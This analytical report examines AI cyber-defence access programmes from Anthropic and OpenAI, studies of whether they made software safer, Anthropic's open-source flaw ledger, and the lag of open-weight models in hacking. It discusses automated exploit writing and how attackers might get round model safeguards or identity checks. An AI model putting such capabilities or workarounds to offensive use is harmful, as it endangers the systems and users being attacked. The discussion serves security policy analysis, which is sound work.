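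| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Most users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming and ranking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though demand was causing delays |
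| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight software | Organisations | 25 | None |

For Defense Access, individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A security firm that wants Red Team Access must provide proof of competence, such as a recent CVE credited to it or a testing accreditation. Smaller firms without such proof can instead show that they have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and have recently done this kind of work. Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have permission to test such systems and explain which of their tasks the Red Team tier doesn't allow. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

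Glasswing's existing members move into Specialized, the strictest tier, and don't need new approval for current models. They qualify whatever they test, while newcomers must show that they test critical infrastructure. An organisation can have access at several tiers at once, so a large company could give most of its security staff Defense Access and reserve the few Specialized seats for one team.

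In an October version of the page, Anthropic said one reason it might turn an organisation away is that the organisation's government could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they may pass the capabilities on or repurpose them. Some of these customers also defend important networks, so the policy probably excludes some legitimate defenders.

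The main terms of the programmes compare as follows:

| | Project Glasswing, as of April 2026 | Cyber Verification Program, as of December 2026 | Daybreak Blue and Red, as of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, with fewer safeguards | Blue: general models with fewer safeguards. Red: specialised models, with GPT-6 Cyber for selected customers first |
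| Who qualifies | Organisations that Anthropic selected, and some open-source maintainers | Verified security professionals and organisations | Approved individuals and organisations |
| Vetting | Selection by Anthropic | Identity or business checks, with more evidence for higher tiers | Identity checks and legal declarations |
| Permitted uses | Finding and fixing flaws in members' own and open-source software, penetration testing | Depends on the tier, by default for the organisation's own systems | Blue: most defensive work. Red: also exploits and penetration testing |
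| Monitoring | Hosted access through Anthropic and three cloud companies | Stored data, with human review of automated warnings | Account monitoring, with extra checks for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Cost | Up to $100 million in shared credits, then $25 and $125 per million tokens read and written | A paid plan or account. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40 per million tokens | Subsidies for public agencies and essential services with limited resources |
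| Duty to share findings | With other members, "to the extent they're able" | None announced | None announced |

TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices for Mythos 5.2 that are 68% lower than those for Mythos Preview. A defender paying for every search could therefore afford about three times as many with the newer model, if each search used the same number of tokens.

Monitoring also has a drawback for defenders, because a company that searches its own code for flaws may not want another company to keep a record of the results. Many business customers normally arrange for the developer to store nothing. Anthropic requires members of its programme to let it retain data unless they already have an exemption. Mythos conversations are stored for 30 days by default, according to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026). OpenAI also limits the use of its more permissive models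 when no data is stored, especially through other companies' platforms, where it can see less about who the users are and what they are doing. Anthropic is working on a version that would let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage they control.

### Withholding a model or withholding permission

Attackers could not misuse Mythos Preview unless they had a member's access, so Anthropic did not need safeguards that could distinguish a defender's request from an attacker's. The drawback was that very few defenders could use the model.

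OpenAI's three access levels in May worked differently. OpenAI said it did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, which was already public. Verified defenders mostly gained permission to do work that the safeguards blocked for everyone else. Many more defenders could take part, but that permission was their only head start. An attacker who got around the safeguards, or passed the identity check with a convincing story, had roughly what the defenders had.

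The two companies' approaches have since become more similar, though in one respect they have swapped positions. Anthropic describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards reaches the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted defenders. OpenAI says the model it now reserves, GPT-6 Cyber, outperforms Astra on most security tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, so an attacker who gets around Astra's safeguards would still have the weaker of the two models.

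It isn't clear how much weaker, and Astra is already very capable. But the comparison suggests the usual description of Anthropic as restrictive and OpenAI as open was out of date by November. Anthropic still restricts its top tier more tightly, through the joint reviews with the government and the limit of 25 users.

### Access through somebody else's product

Both companies also reach defenders without direct access to the reserved model. Since August, Anthropic has run Mythos inside Claude Security, its tool for scanning code. Enterprise customers can use the tool without joining the Verification Program. They receive findings about their code, which are much harder to misuse than a model that takes any instruction.

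Security companies can build similar services, but Anthropic requires a firm to get separate approval before using its access for clients. In a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only the finished work. In October Anthropic wasn't reviewing applications for products that customers run themselves. By December it was accepting applications for such products if they were defensive and customers couldn't direct the model or see its raw output.

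OpenAI opened this route earlier, in June, when it let security vendors put GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into their products, as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* now gives examples from sixteen companies. Cloudflare, which carries a large amount of internet traffic, uses the models to rank flaws in live systems, propose patches and design temporary protections. TrendAI uses them to study patches and find out what was wrong with the old software, a defensive use of patch diffing.

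Giving early access to security vendors may reach more organisations than giving them direct accounts. A water company with two IT staff is unlikely to search for new flaws itself, but it may already pay a vendor that can. The company still depends on the vendor to choose the right problems, and its own staff still have to install the patch.

### Governments and other developers

The US government had access to Mythos before the release of Fable 5, according to South China Morning Post, and in May the White House was considering how to use the model to protect federal networks. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told CyberScoop that he saw its potential but was unsure how it would perform in real conditions. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the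 European Union's cybersecurity agency, received access in June. The European Commission was also discussing access with OpenAI in May.

OpenAI has since backed a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. If most of that money reaches these organisations, which Glasswing's first group mostly left out, it would be a much larger commitment than Anthropic's original credits.

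The US government can also take access away. Sometime after the June release, it issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic. The suspension did not end the programme, and vetted defenders could use Mythos 5.1 by October. But because the government can suspend access, a developer cannot fully guarantee the length of defenders' head start, even while it keeps control of its model.

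Google is a founding member of Glasswing and also competes with both companies for security customers. Its best-documented help to outside defenders is fixing software flaws with CodeMender. Maintainers don't need an account or an identity check to receive a patch, but Google decides which flaws to work on.

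## Has early access made software safer so far?

Early access has led large technology companies to disclose, and usually fix, far more flaws in their own products. Nobody has yet shown that attackers succeed less often as a result. Fixes have come much more slowly in the open-source projects that Anthropic itself searches, where maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws by November 2026.

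### What changed at the firms with access

The most thorough study so far is by Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London. He collected all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026 and identified whose products each one affected. He compared 13 organisations that had Mythos Preview (Anthropic itself, its eleven launch partners, and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms. None of these firms could get the model, because Anthropic's terms had barred Chinese-controlled companies since September 2025.

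It would be misleading to look only at the 13 organisations before and after April, because disclosures might have risen everywhere for other reasons. Economists deal with this by a method called *difference-in-differences*, which sets the change in one group against the change in another. Suppose a Glasswing firm's monthly disclosures triple while those of firms without access rise by half. The estimated effect of access is then a doubling, since 3 divided by 1.5 is 2. Mosk's version is

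$$\log(1+N_{it})=\alpha_i+\delta_t+\beta A_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

where $N_{it}$ is the number of flaws disclosed in firm $i$'s products in month $t$, $\alpha_i$ is the firm's usual level, and $\delta_t$ is whatever changed for all firms that month. $A_{it}$ is 1 once the firm has access and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the part that the other terms don't explain. The effect of access is $\beta$.

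Mosk estimates $\beta$ at 0.784 for October 2025 to September 2026, so access multiplied disclosures by $e^{0.784}$, or about 2.2. That is about 36 more flaws per firm per month, from a starting average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, meaning those that could do more damage than the median CVE, rose by about 150%. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing authorisation checks, roughly doubled. That increase is some evidence that AI-assisted searching works for more than the memory-safety flaws that dominate Anthropic's published examples.

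The simple average rose even more, from 29 disclosures per firm per month to 116. Microsoft and Google account for most of that increase. Microsoft's monthly average rose from 100 before the launch to 592 between June and September, and Google's rose from 70 to 671. Mosk's main estimate depends on proportional changes and gives each firm equal weight, so it describes a typical member better than it describes the total.

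Two checks support the comparison. The groups' disclosures did not clearly diverge in the months before access, and Mosk found no effect when he repeated the test with a fake launch date a year earlier. The companies also don't seem to have been releasing a backlog of old reports. A vendor usually reserves a CVE number once it has confirmed a flaw, and the Glasswing firms' median time from reservation to publication fell from 75 days to 22.

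### How much of the rise is due to Mythos Preview?

Chinese firms differ from Microsoft or Apple in many ways besides access to one model. Mosk therefore repeated the comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel. Against these firms, the estimated rise was only about 40%, and the statistical evidence for it was weak.

That estimate could be too low. It covers only April and May, and the rise at the Glasswing firms was larger in later months. Later months were left out because Anthropic may have given some of the 26 firms access in June. Some of the 26 may also have had the model since April, when Anthropic gave it to more than 40 organisations without naming them. But large Western firms are in one respect a better comparison than the Chinese firms, because they could use the same public AI models as the Glasswing firms, while the Chinese firms could use none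 of Anthropic's models.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released to the public in February, may explain part of the difference. When Mosk allowed for a separate change at the Glasswing firms starting in February, the rise he attributed to Mythos Preview fell from about 120% to about 63%. This adjustment may be too large, because it attributes March's rise to Opus 4.6 even though the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview that month.

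Mosk's estimate of the effect of access also includes a lot of work that people did without Mythos Preview. Flaws credited to a Glasswing firm's own staff rose from an average of 4 a month to 32, as one would expect if they had a powerful new tool. But flaws credited to outsiders rose from 18 to 54, a larger increase in absolute terms. Some of these outsiders may have worked for Anthropic or another member. Flaws credited to individuals with no stated employer, most of whom presumably had no access, also tripled, from 11 to 33. These individuals may have used public models, or the publicity around Glasswing may have drawn them to these products.

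Many of the outsiders were newcomers, and more established researchers seem to have moved to other vendors' code. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams who were credited in 2024 with finding a flaw. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, relative to researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other non-Chinese vendors, and they were no less likely to be active in a given month.

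This makes sense for people who earn *bug bounties*, the payments companies offer for valid reports. If a vendor is already searching its own code with a strong model, an outsider may earn more by searching someone else's. Firms without the model then also benefit somewhat from it. The effect is small, though, at about one flaw fewer every two years for each researcher who had mostly worked on the Glasswing firms' code. Mosk also warns that part of this drop may continue a decline that began in 2025.

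### Did repair keep up?

Early access has made software safer against flaws that became public. Mosk used reports from the Zero Day Initiative to measure how long vendors took to ship a fix, and he found no sign that the Glasswing firms had slowed down. His estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. He also found that Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users and had to pass on many of the same fixes, still took a median of one day to do so.

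These measures leave out flaws that nobody has fixed or announced yet, so they would miss a backlog. In May, Anthropic said it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within the first month or so. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month across the 13 organisations, a rate at which publishing 10,000 would take almost two years. The comparison is rough, because the 10,000 flaws belong to many more organisations and companies fix some flaws without publishing a CVE. Still, vendors may be fixing announced flaws on time while a much larger number remain unannounced and unfixed.

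### Did attackers lose anything?

Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the flaws in the Glasswing firms' software within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. Most of the drop was in zero-days, flaws that attackers were already using when the vendor announced them.

The results differ somewhat between the two comparison groups:

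| Change at the Glasswing firms | Compared with 267 Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40%, weak evidence |
| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | No clear change |
| Share exploited within three months | No clear change | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Share already exploited at publication | Down 0.8 points from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% |
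| Number exploited | Too few Chinese cases for a reliable estimate | No clear change |

The last row matters most for safety. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months of publication. The share of flaws exploited can fall even if this number doesn't. If a company publishes 100 flaws and attackers exploit two of them, the share is 2%. If a model then finds another 100 that nobody was using, the share falls to 1%, but attackers still exploit the same two flaws.

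If models found many flaws by reading code, zero-days would almost automatically become a smaller share of all known flaws, even if there were just as many attacks as before. Companies learn about many zero-days because somebody detects an attack, and the flaws that models find this way would add to the total without adding to that group.

The unchanged number of exploited flaws is still mildly good news, because publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it. The additional flaws looked about as likely to be exploited as earlier ones, according to a standard predictive score. The number with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in step with disclosures. Attackers therefore had many more flaws to choose from but apparently didn't exploit more of them. Mosk attributes this to attackers having limited capacity and picking the flaws that benefit them most.

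But the evidence is thin. The count of exploited flaws compares the Glasswing firms with the 26 non-Chinese firms, so it covers only two months of publications after the launch. Mosk's standard errors imply a 95% range from a fall of about 68% to a rise of about 38%. He calls the decline in the share exploited "suggestive rather than established". If defenders are finding flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, the benefit should come later, because attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used in the summer by the time April began.

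### Anthropic's open-source ledger

Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself, separately from its partners. It publishes a dashboard with running totals and a ledger with the hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. By 22 May, it had scanned more than 1,000 projects and found 23,019 potential vulnerabilities, of which Mythos Preview rated 6,202 as high or critical severity. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

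Schneier (2026) found these numbers suspicious in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He noted that almost nothing had been patched and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust without releasing the details. Anthropic had offered three explanations for the low patch count: most flaws were still early in their 90-day disclosure window, it was probably missing some patches that projects had made without announcing them, and maintainers were overloaded.

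The first explanation no longer accounts for much. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities by 22 May, and the longest period its policy normally allows, 135 days, had passed for all of them by early October. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patches in total. Even if all of these were for the first 1,596 flaws, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them. Some of the unpatched flaws may be duplicates, or flaws that maintainers decided not to fix.

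By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects. The share with a known patch had risen from 6% to 12% since May, but the number without one had grown from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Maintainers were repairing flaws faster than in the spring, but much more slowly than Anthropic was reporting them.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed these figures since April and reads them more harshly. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 26,153 findings in September. Only 2,736 of them were in the ledger, and 202 were marked there as fixed, or 0.8% of all findings. His November update counted 217 fixed out of 37,966, or about 0.6%, as summarised in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

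These percentages make repair look worse than it is, because most of the findings have never reached a maintainer. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the total includes every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. By November, outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 findings. The 0.6% therefore mainly shows that Anthropic can generate suspected flaws far faster than people can check them. The 12% is a better measure of how well maintainers are coping, because it is based only on flaws reported to them.

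The number of fixes is in dispute too. The ledger's 217 is about a third of the 629 on the dashboard, and the gap isn't new. In June, Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found 27 fixed entries in the ledger when Anthropic had announced 88 published advisories. The two have changed as follows:

| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
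| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. The ledger may mark a flaw as fixed only after its disclosure window has closed. Anthropic names a project only once that window has closed, and Garrity could tell that the 202 fixed entries came from 113 projects. If so, the ledger will eventually catch up. If not, either the ledger is incomplete or the dashboard includes patches that outsiders can't verify.

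### What the reports are worth to maintainers

Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is harder to dismiss. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. In the spring, the mostly outside reviewers had also rejected or lowered more than a third of Mythos Preview's high and critical ratings. Maintainers know how people use their software, so they may recognize when an attacker could hardly ever reach a flaw. They may also play down problems in their own code, but probably not enough to explain a 40-point gap.

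Anthropic reported in November that 94.2% of the reviewed findings were real. Garrity questions this because the ledger now lists 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. Anthropic's figure counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix as real, so it measures only what share of the findings are bugs. Maintainers also want to know whether a bug is new and whether it matters.

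Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, said on 6 November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity. Someone had to examine all 34 to find out which were real. Other projects may get more out of such reports, since curl is so heavily audited.

Anthropic has since passed more of the checking on to maintainers. On 8 October it said it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" and launched OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. By 2 November it had lowered its count of these reports to 3,225 after finding that many of its reports duplicated others. Maintainers can judge the reports better than an outside firm can,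 but they probably didn't expect so many duplicates. Anthropic had not replied to Poireault's questions about Garrity's November analysis when the article appeared.

### Why both pictures can be right

Mosk's results and the ledger mostly describe different software. Mosk counts flaws in the products of 13 organisations, most of them very large companies, while the ledger covers only Anthropic's scans of open-source projects. Companies such as Microsoft can assign paid staff to repairs, but many open-source projects have to wait for volunteers. Anthropic reported in May that customers of its Claude Security tool had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and it attributed the speed mainly to customers fixing their own code.

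Mosk's data contain a hint of the same difference. Disclosures by the Linux Foundation, the only open-source organisation among his 13, hardly changed. They averaged 9 a month before the launch, 13 in April and May, and between 9 and 10 from June to September. The large increases came from companies, but a single open-source organisation is weak evidence of a difference.

The two sources also start counting at different stages. A CVE normally appears when a flaw is ready for publication, often together with the fix, so Mosk counts flaws that have made it through most of the repair process. The dashboard starts with suspected flaws that haven't been checked and shows how few get that far. The companies don't publish such a dashboard, but one might also show a long backlog, given how many flaws they reported finding in the first month.

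Based on the two sources, the head start seems to have helped most where an organisation owned the code, could search it directly with the model and had the staff to repair it. There has been much less progress so far where Anthropic searched the code and someone else had to repair it.

### Firefox, Cloudflare and the Linux kernel

According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The two searches may not have been equally large, so the newer model isn't necessarily ten times better. Firefox is open-source, but Mozilla employs people to maintain it, and their fixes suggest that open-source projects with paid staff can repair software quickly. The fixes also probably reached users sooner than most software fixes do, because browsers update themselves on most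 computers.

Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical severity, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these bugs Cloudflare has fixed. Mosk also cites a count by Epoch AI, which found a similar jump in serious flaws disclosed by 21 large technology companies after the launch. This supports his finding that disclosures rose, but the evidence is only partly independent because some of the companies are in both counts.

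In October, OpenAI ran its new security model on a harder target, the Linux kernel. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a system that looks for flaws, proves that an attacker could use them and writes patches. Each of the 948 flaws in its final set lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it, which is called *privilege escalation*. The run cost $1.2 million.

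According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), one group of agents picked out the 7% of the kernel that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security. A second group found 2,308 possible bugs there within 12 hours, and a third took 30 hours to reproduce 1,724 of them. Other agents then wrote 1,169 working exploits, which OpenAI grouped by cause into 948 separate flaws. Staff check every exploit and patch before sending anything to the kernel's maintainers.

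OpenAI's system found 948 security flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote a patch for each, but after ten days only 61 of the flaws had a patch in the main kernel, and another 43 had patches in preparation. The title of Fadilpašić's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (2026) is therefore easy to misread as meaning that the kernel already includes all the fixes. The low number is weak evidence of how the work will turn out, because ten days is very little time and the maintainers had asked OpenAI to start with the most serious flaws.

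It isn't clear that OpenAI's reports led to those 61 patches. People were already publicly reporting and discussing another 299 of the 948 flaws. Subtracting both groups leaves 588, the number that Business Today described as previously unknown. This suggests that other people had independently found the other 360, or 38%. If so, different people often find the same flaw, at least in code that many are searching. That strengthens the case for repairing flaws early, because attackers may well find the same ones. It also means that some of the repairs would have happened without OpenAI.

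### What would show that software is safer

The best measure would be the number of successful attacks on systems in use. Researchers could compare products whose makers had early access with similar products whose makers did not, adjusting for how many people use each. Mosk's count of exploited flaws comes closest, but it records only whether attackers used a flaw, so one used against a single company counts the same as one used against ten thousand.

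Mosk also can't see whether users installed the patches. Vendors and cloud companies could help by publishing how many of their customers' machines run the patched version 30 or 90 days after its release. If users install patches slowly, doubling the number of published flaws could leave them exposed to more known flaws than before, even though the newest version of every product is safer.

It is still uncertain whether attackers want the flaws that AI finds. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered with the help of AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities in the first half of the year. Mosk's results suggest that attackers were less interested in the additional flaws at the Glasswing firms. With only 14 cases, the true rate could easily be half as high or more than one and a half times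 as high, so the two findings may not conflict. But if attackers exploit AI-found flaws as often as others, publishing them protects only the people who install the patch in time.

Repaired flaws are also hard to connect to early access. In April, VulnCheck found 40 CVEs that credited Anthropic's researchers, but only one that explicitly named Glasswing. Partners could solve much of this problem by recording which model found each flaw and publishing the totals, without revealing anything about unfixed flaws.

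Even with better records, it would take time to tell whether early access had made software safer. The Glasswing firms have about four zero-days a month, or 24 in half a year. If early access prevented a quarter of them, there would be 18, a difference that could easily be chance. Over two years, the same effect would reduce the number from 96 to 72, which would be much stronger evidence. But by then attackers may have comparable models, and their gains could hide the defenders' gains. Only a very large fall in attacks would be noticeable within the first year, and the figures up to October don't show one.

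## How soon do attackers get comparable models?

An attacker without access to Mythos Preview can wait for someone to publish the weights of a comparable model. Most recent estimates put this lag at four to seven months for hacking skills. In August 2026, less than five months after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a Chinese company released an open-weight model that roughly equalled Mythos Preview on one difficult test but trailed it on others.

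### How to measure a lag

Evaluators measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by giving it and several older closed models the same tasks, finding the closed model with the most similar score, and counting the months between the two releases. The most detailed example is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. It found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking exercises. The two models were released 4.3 months apart, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026), so that is the lag on those exercises.

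Closed models come out at irregular intervals, and an open-weight model often falls between two of them in capability. AISI matched V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older. Import AI places V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, which would put the lag at five to about eight months.

A lag measured this way is also close to the shortest wait defenders can expect. GLM-5.2 made Opus 4.6's level of capability freely available after 4.3 months, but attackers who needed a slightly better model had to wait for the next open-weight release.

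The choice of release date also matters. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched its model Kimi K3 on 16 July but planned to publish the weights up to 11 days later, and TechInformed confirms that it later published them. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on 14 August. It held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The later date matters more for defenders because the model stays closed until then.

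### Four months or seven?

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro in two ways. Each model got five attempts at each short exercise, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten attempts at The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens each. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general ability as well as hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of hacking tests and found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. The estimates compare as follows:

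| Evaluator and test | Open-weight model | What it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short exercises | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short exercises | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
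| CAISI, all tests | GLM-5.2 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |

AISI summarises its results as a lag of four to seven months, with the lower figure from the short exercises and the higher one from The Last Ones. In that simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then got stuck. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking, so its lag on this test was longer than AISI's range. AISI puts less weight on the simulated networks because it has only a few of them.

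The lag seems to have shrunk since 2025. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September of that year. But the old and new ranges overlap, and the new one is based on two models. Barry's later estimate of six to seven months does not suggest that the lag has kept shrinking.

It isn't clear whether open-weight models lag further behind in hacking than in other skills. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the leading models in hacking than overall. Epoch AI found a longer lag in hacking than on its general index, where the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. Part of the disagreement may arise because Epoch AI's general figure is an average over several models, while its hacking figure covers only GLM-5.3.

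The choice of tasks probably explains some of the rest. Only 8 of AISI's 70 short exercises are at expert level, while the tests in Epoch AI's index mostly measure how well a model builds exploits. An open-weight model that has caught up on the more routine skills will therefore look better in AISI's exercises than in Epoch AI's index. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty, but eight expert tasks are too few to reveal small differences.

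Kimi K3's strengths are uneven. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model never reached the top level of ExploitBench, which requires running any code the attacker likes. The leading American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives K3's overall score as 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 76.2% for the leading American models. K3 earned all its points for partial progress towards an attack.

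The two institutes don't convert K3's results into months. The Last Ones allows a rough estimate, because K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average and Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 in AISI's spring evaluation. If those results are comparable, K3's lag on this test was between five and six months. K3 also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, which no model had done before Mythos Preview. On exploitation its lag was probably longer. The Decoder suggests a possible reason, which is that Moonshot may have trained K3 on answers from Claude, whose safeguards block most requests for exploits. (See *Can leaks, theft or misuse end the head start early?*)

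### Had an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview by December 2026?

Anthropic thinks models with capabilities similar to those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could easily be due to chance. The article also reports that GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4 of 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic test, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed all of them.

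Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to warn about open-weight rivals, but it has little to gain from exaggerating how quickly a rival caught up with its own model. The result is also surprising after K3's failure a month earlier. If K3 had succeeded as often as GLM-5.3, it should have produced about five complete exploits in 41 attempts, but it produced none. GLM-5.3 may be much better at producing exploits, or Anthropic's test setup may have helped it perform better.

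Epoch AI's index suggests that GLM-5.3 had not quite caught up. Six or seven months before its late August release was late January or February, around the time of Opus 4.6 and before Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular also found clear limits, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, though this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen similar progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, which came out about eight months before GLM-5.3.

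Irregular also found that memorisation may inflate some high scores. In a separate test, it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had drawn on its memory of the original code in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that was already in the original. Closed models also draw on memory in this way, so it's uncertain whether memorisation makes the lag look shorter or longer than it is.

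GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox fixes into working attacks in an experiment at Epoch AI, described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). Mozilla publishes the code of a Firefox fix before users receive the new version. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that were public when each of six Firefox versions came out, between 17 September and 26 October. The model had to build a web page that could read a file on any visitor's computer, and it succeeded against all six versions. It can't have memorised the answers, because the versions came out after GLM-5.3 did, so it had to work out the flaws from the fixes.

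Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took no more than 48 hours. To attack the most recent versions of Firefox, GLM-5.3 combined an unpublished flaw with one it had identified from a fix. Ament and colleagues reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which patched it on 27 October. They also spent around $100,000 trying to attack Chrome in the same way, without success. The Firefox work cost over $100,000 in total, including the experiments needed to build a realistic test environment, so a criminal starting from nothing might pay far more than $1,000 for the first attack.

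These results suggest that by December an open-weight model had roughly matched Mythos Preview at turning known flaws into exploits, at least in the part of Chrome that ExploitBench covers. The evidence for a match is weaker for attacks on whole networks. K3 averaged 17 steps in The Last Ones, well short of the 22 that AISI first measured for Mythos Preview, and AISI later tested a stronger version of Mythos Preview. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of another model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November. Ament and colleagues thought it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

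An attacker whose model matches Mythos Preview is still behind some defenders, who now have Mythos 5.2. When Anthropic tested models on 1,829 already public flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%. A Mozilla engineer quoted by Help Net Security says that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in searches of Firefox. Defenders with access to Mythos 5.2 can still find flaws that an attacker with GLM-5.3 would miss. But they have lost most of the head start they gained in April in the exploitation skills that worried Anthropic most.

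### Why a jump is hard to forecast from a lag

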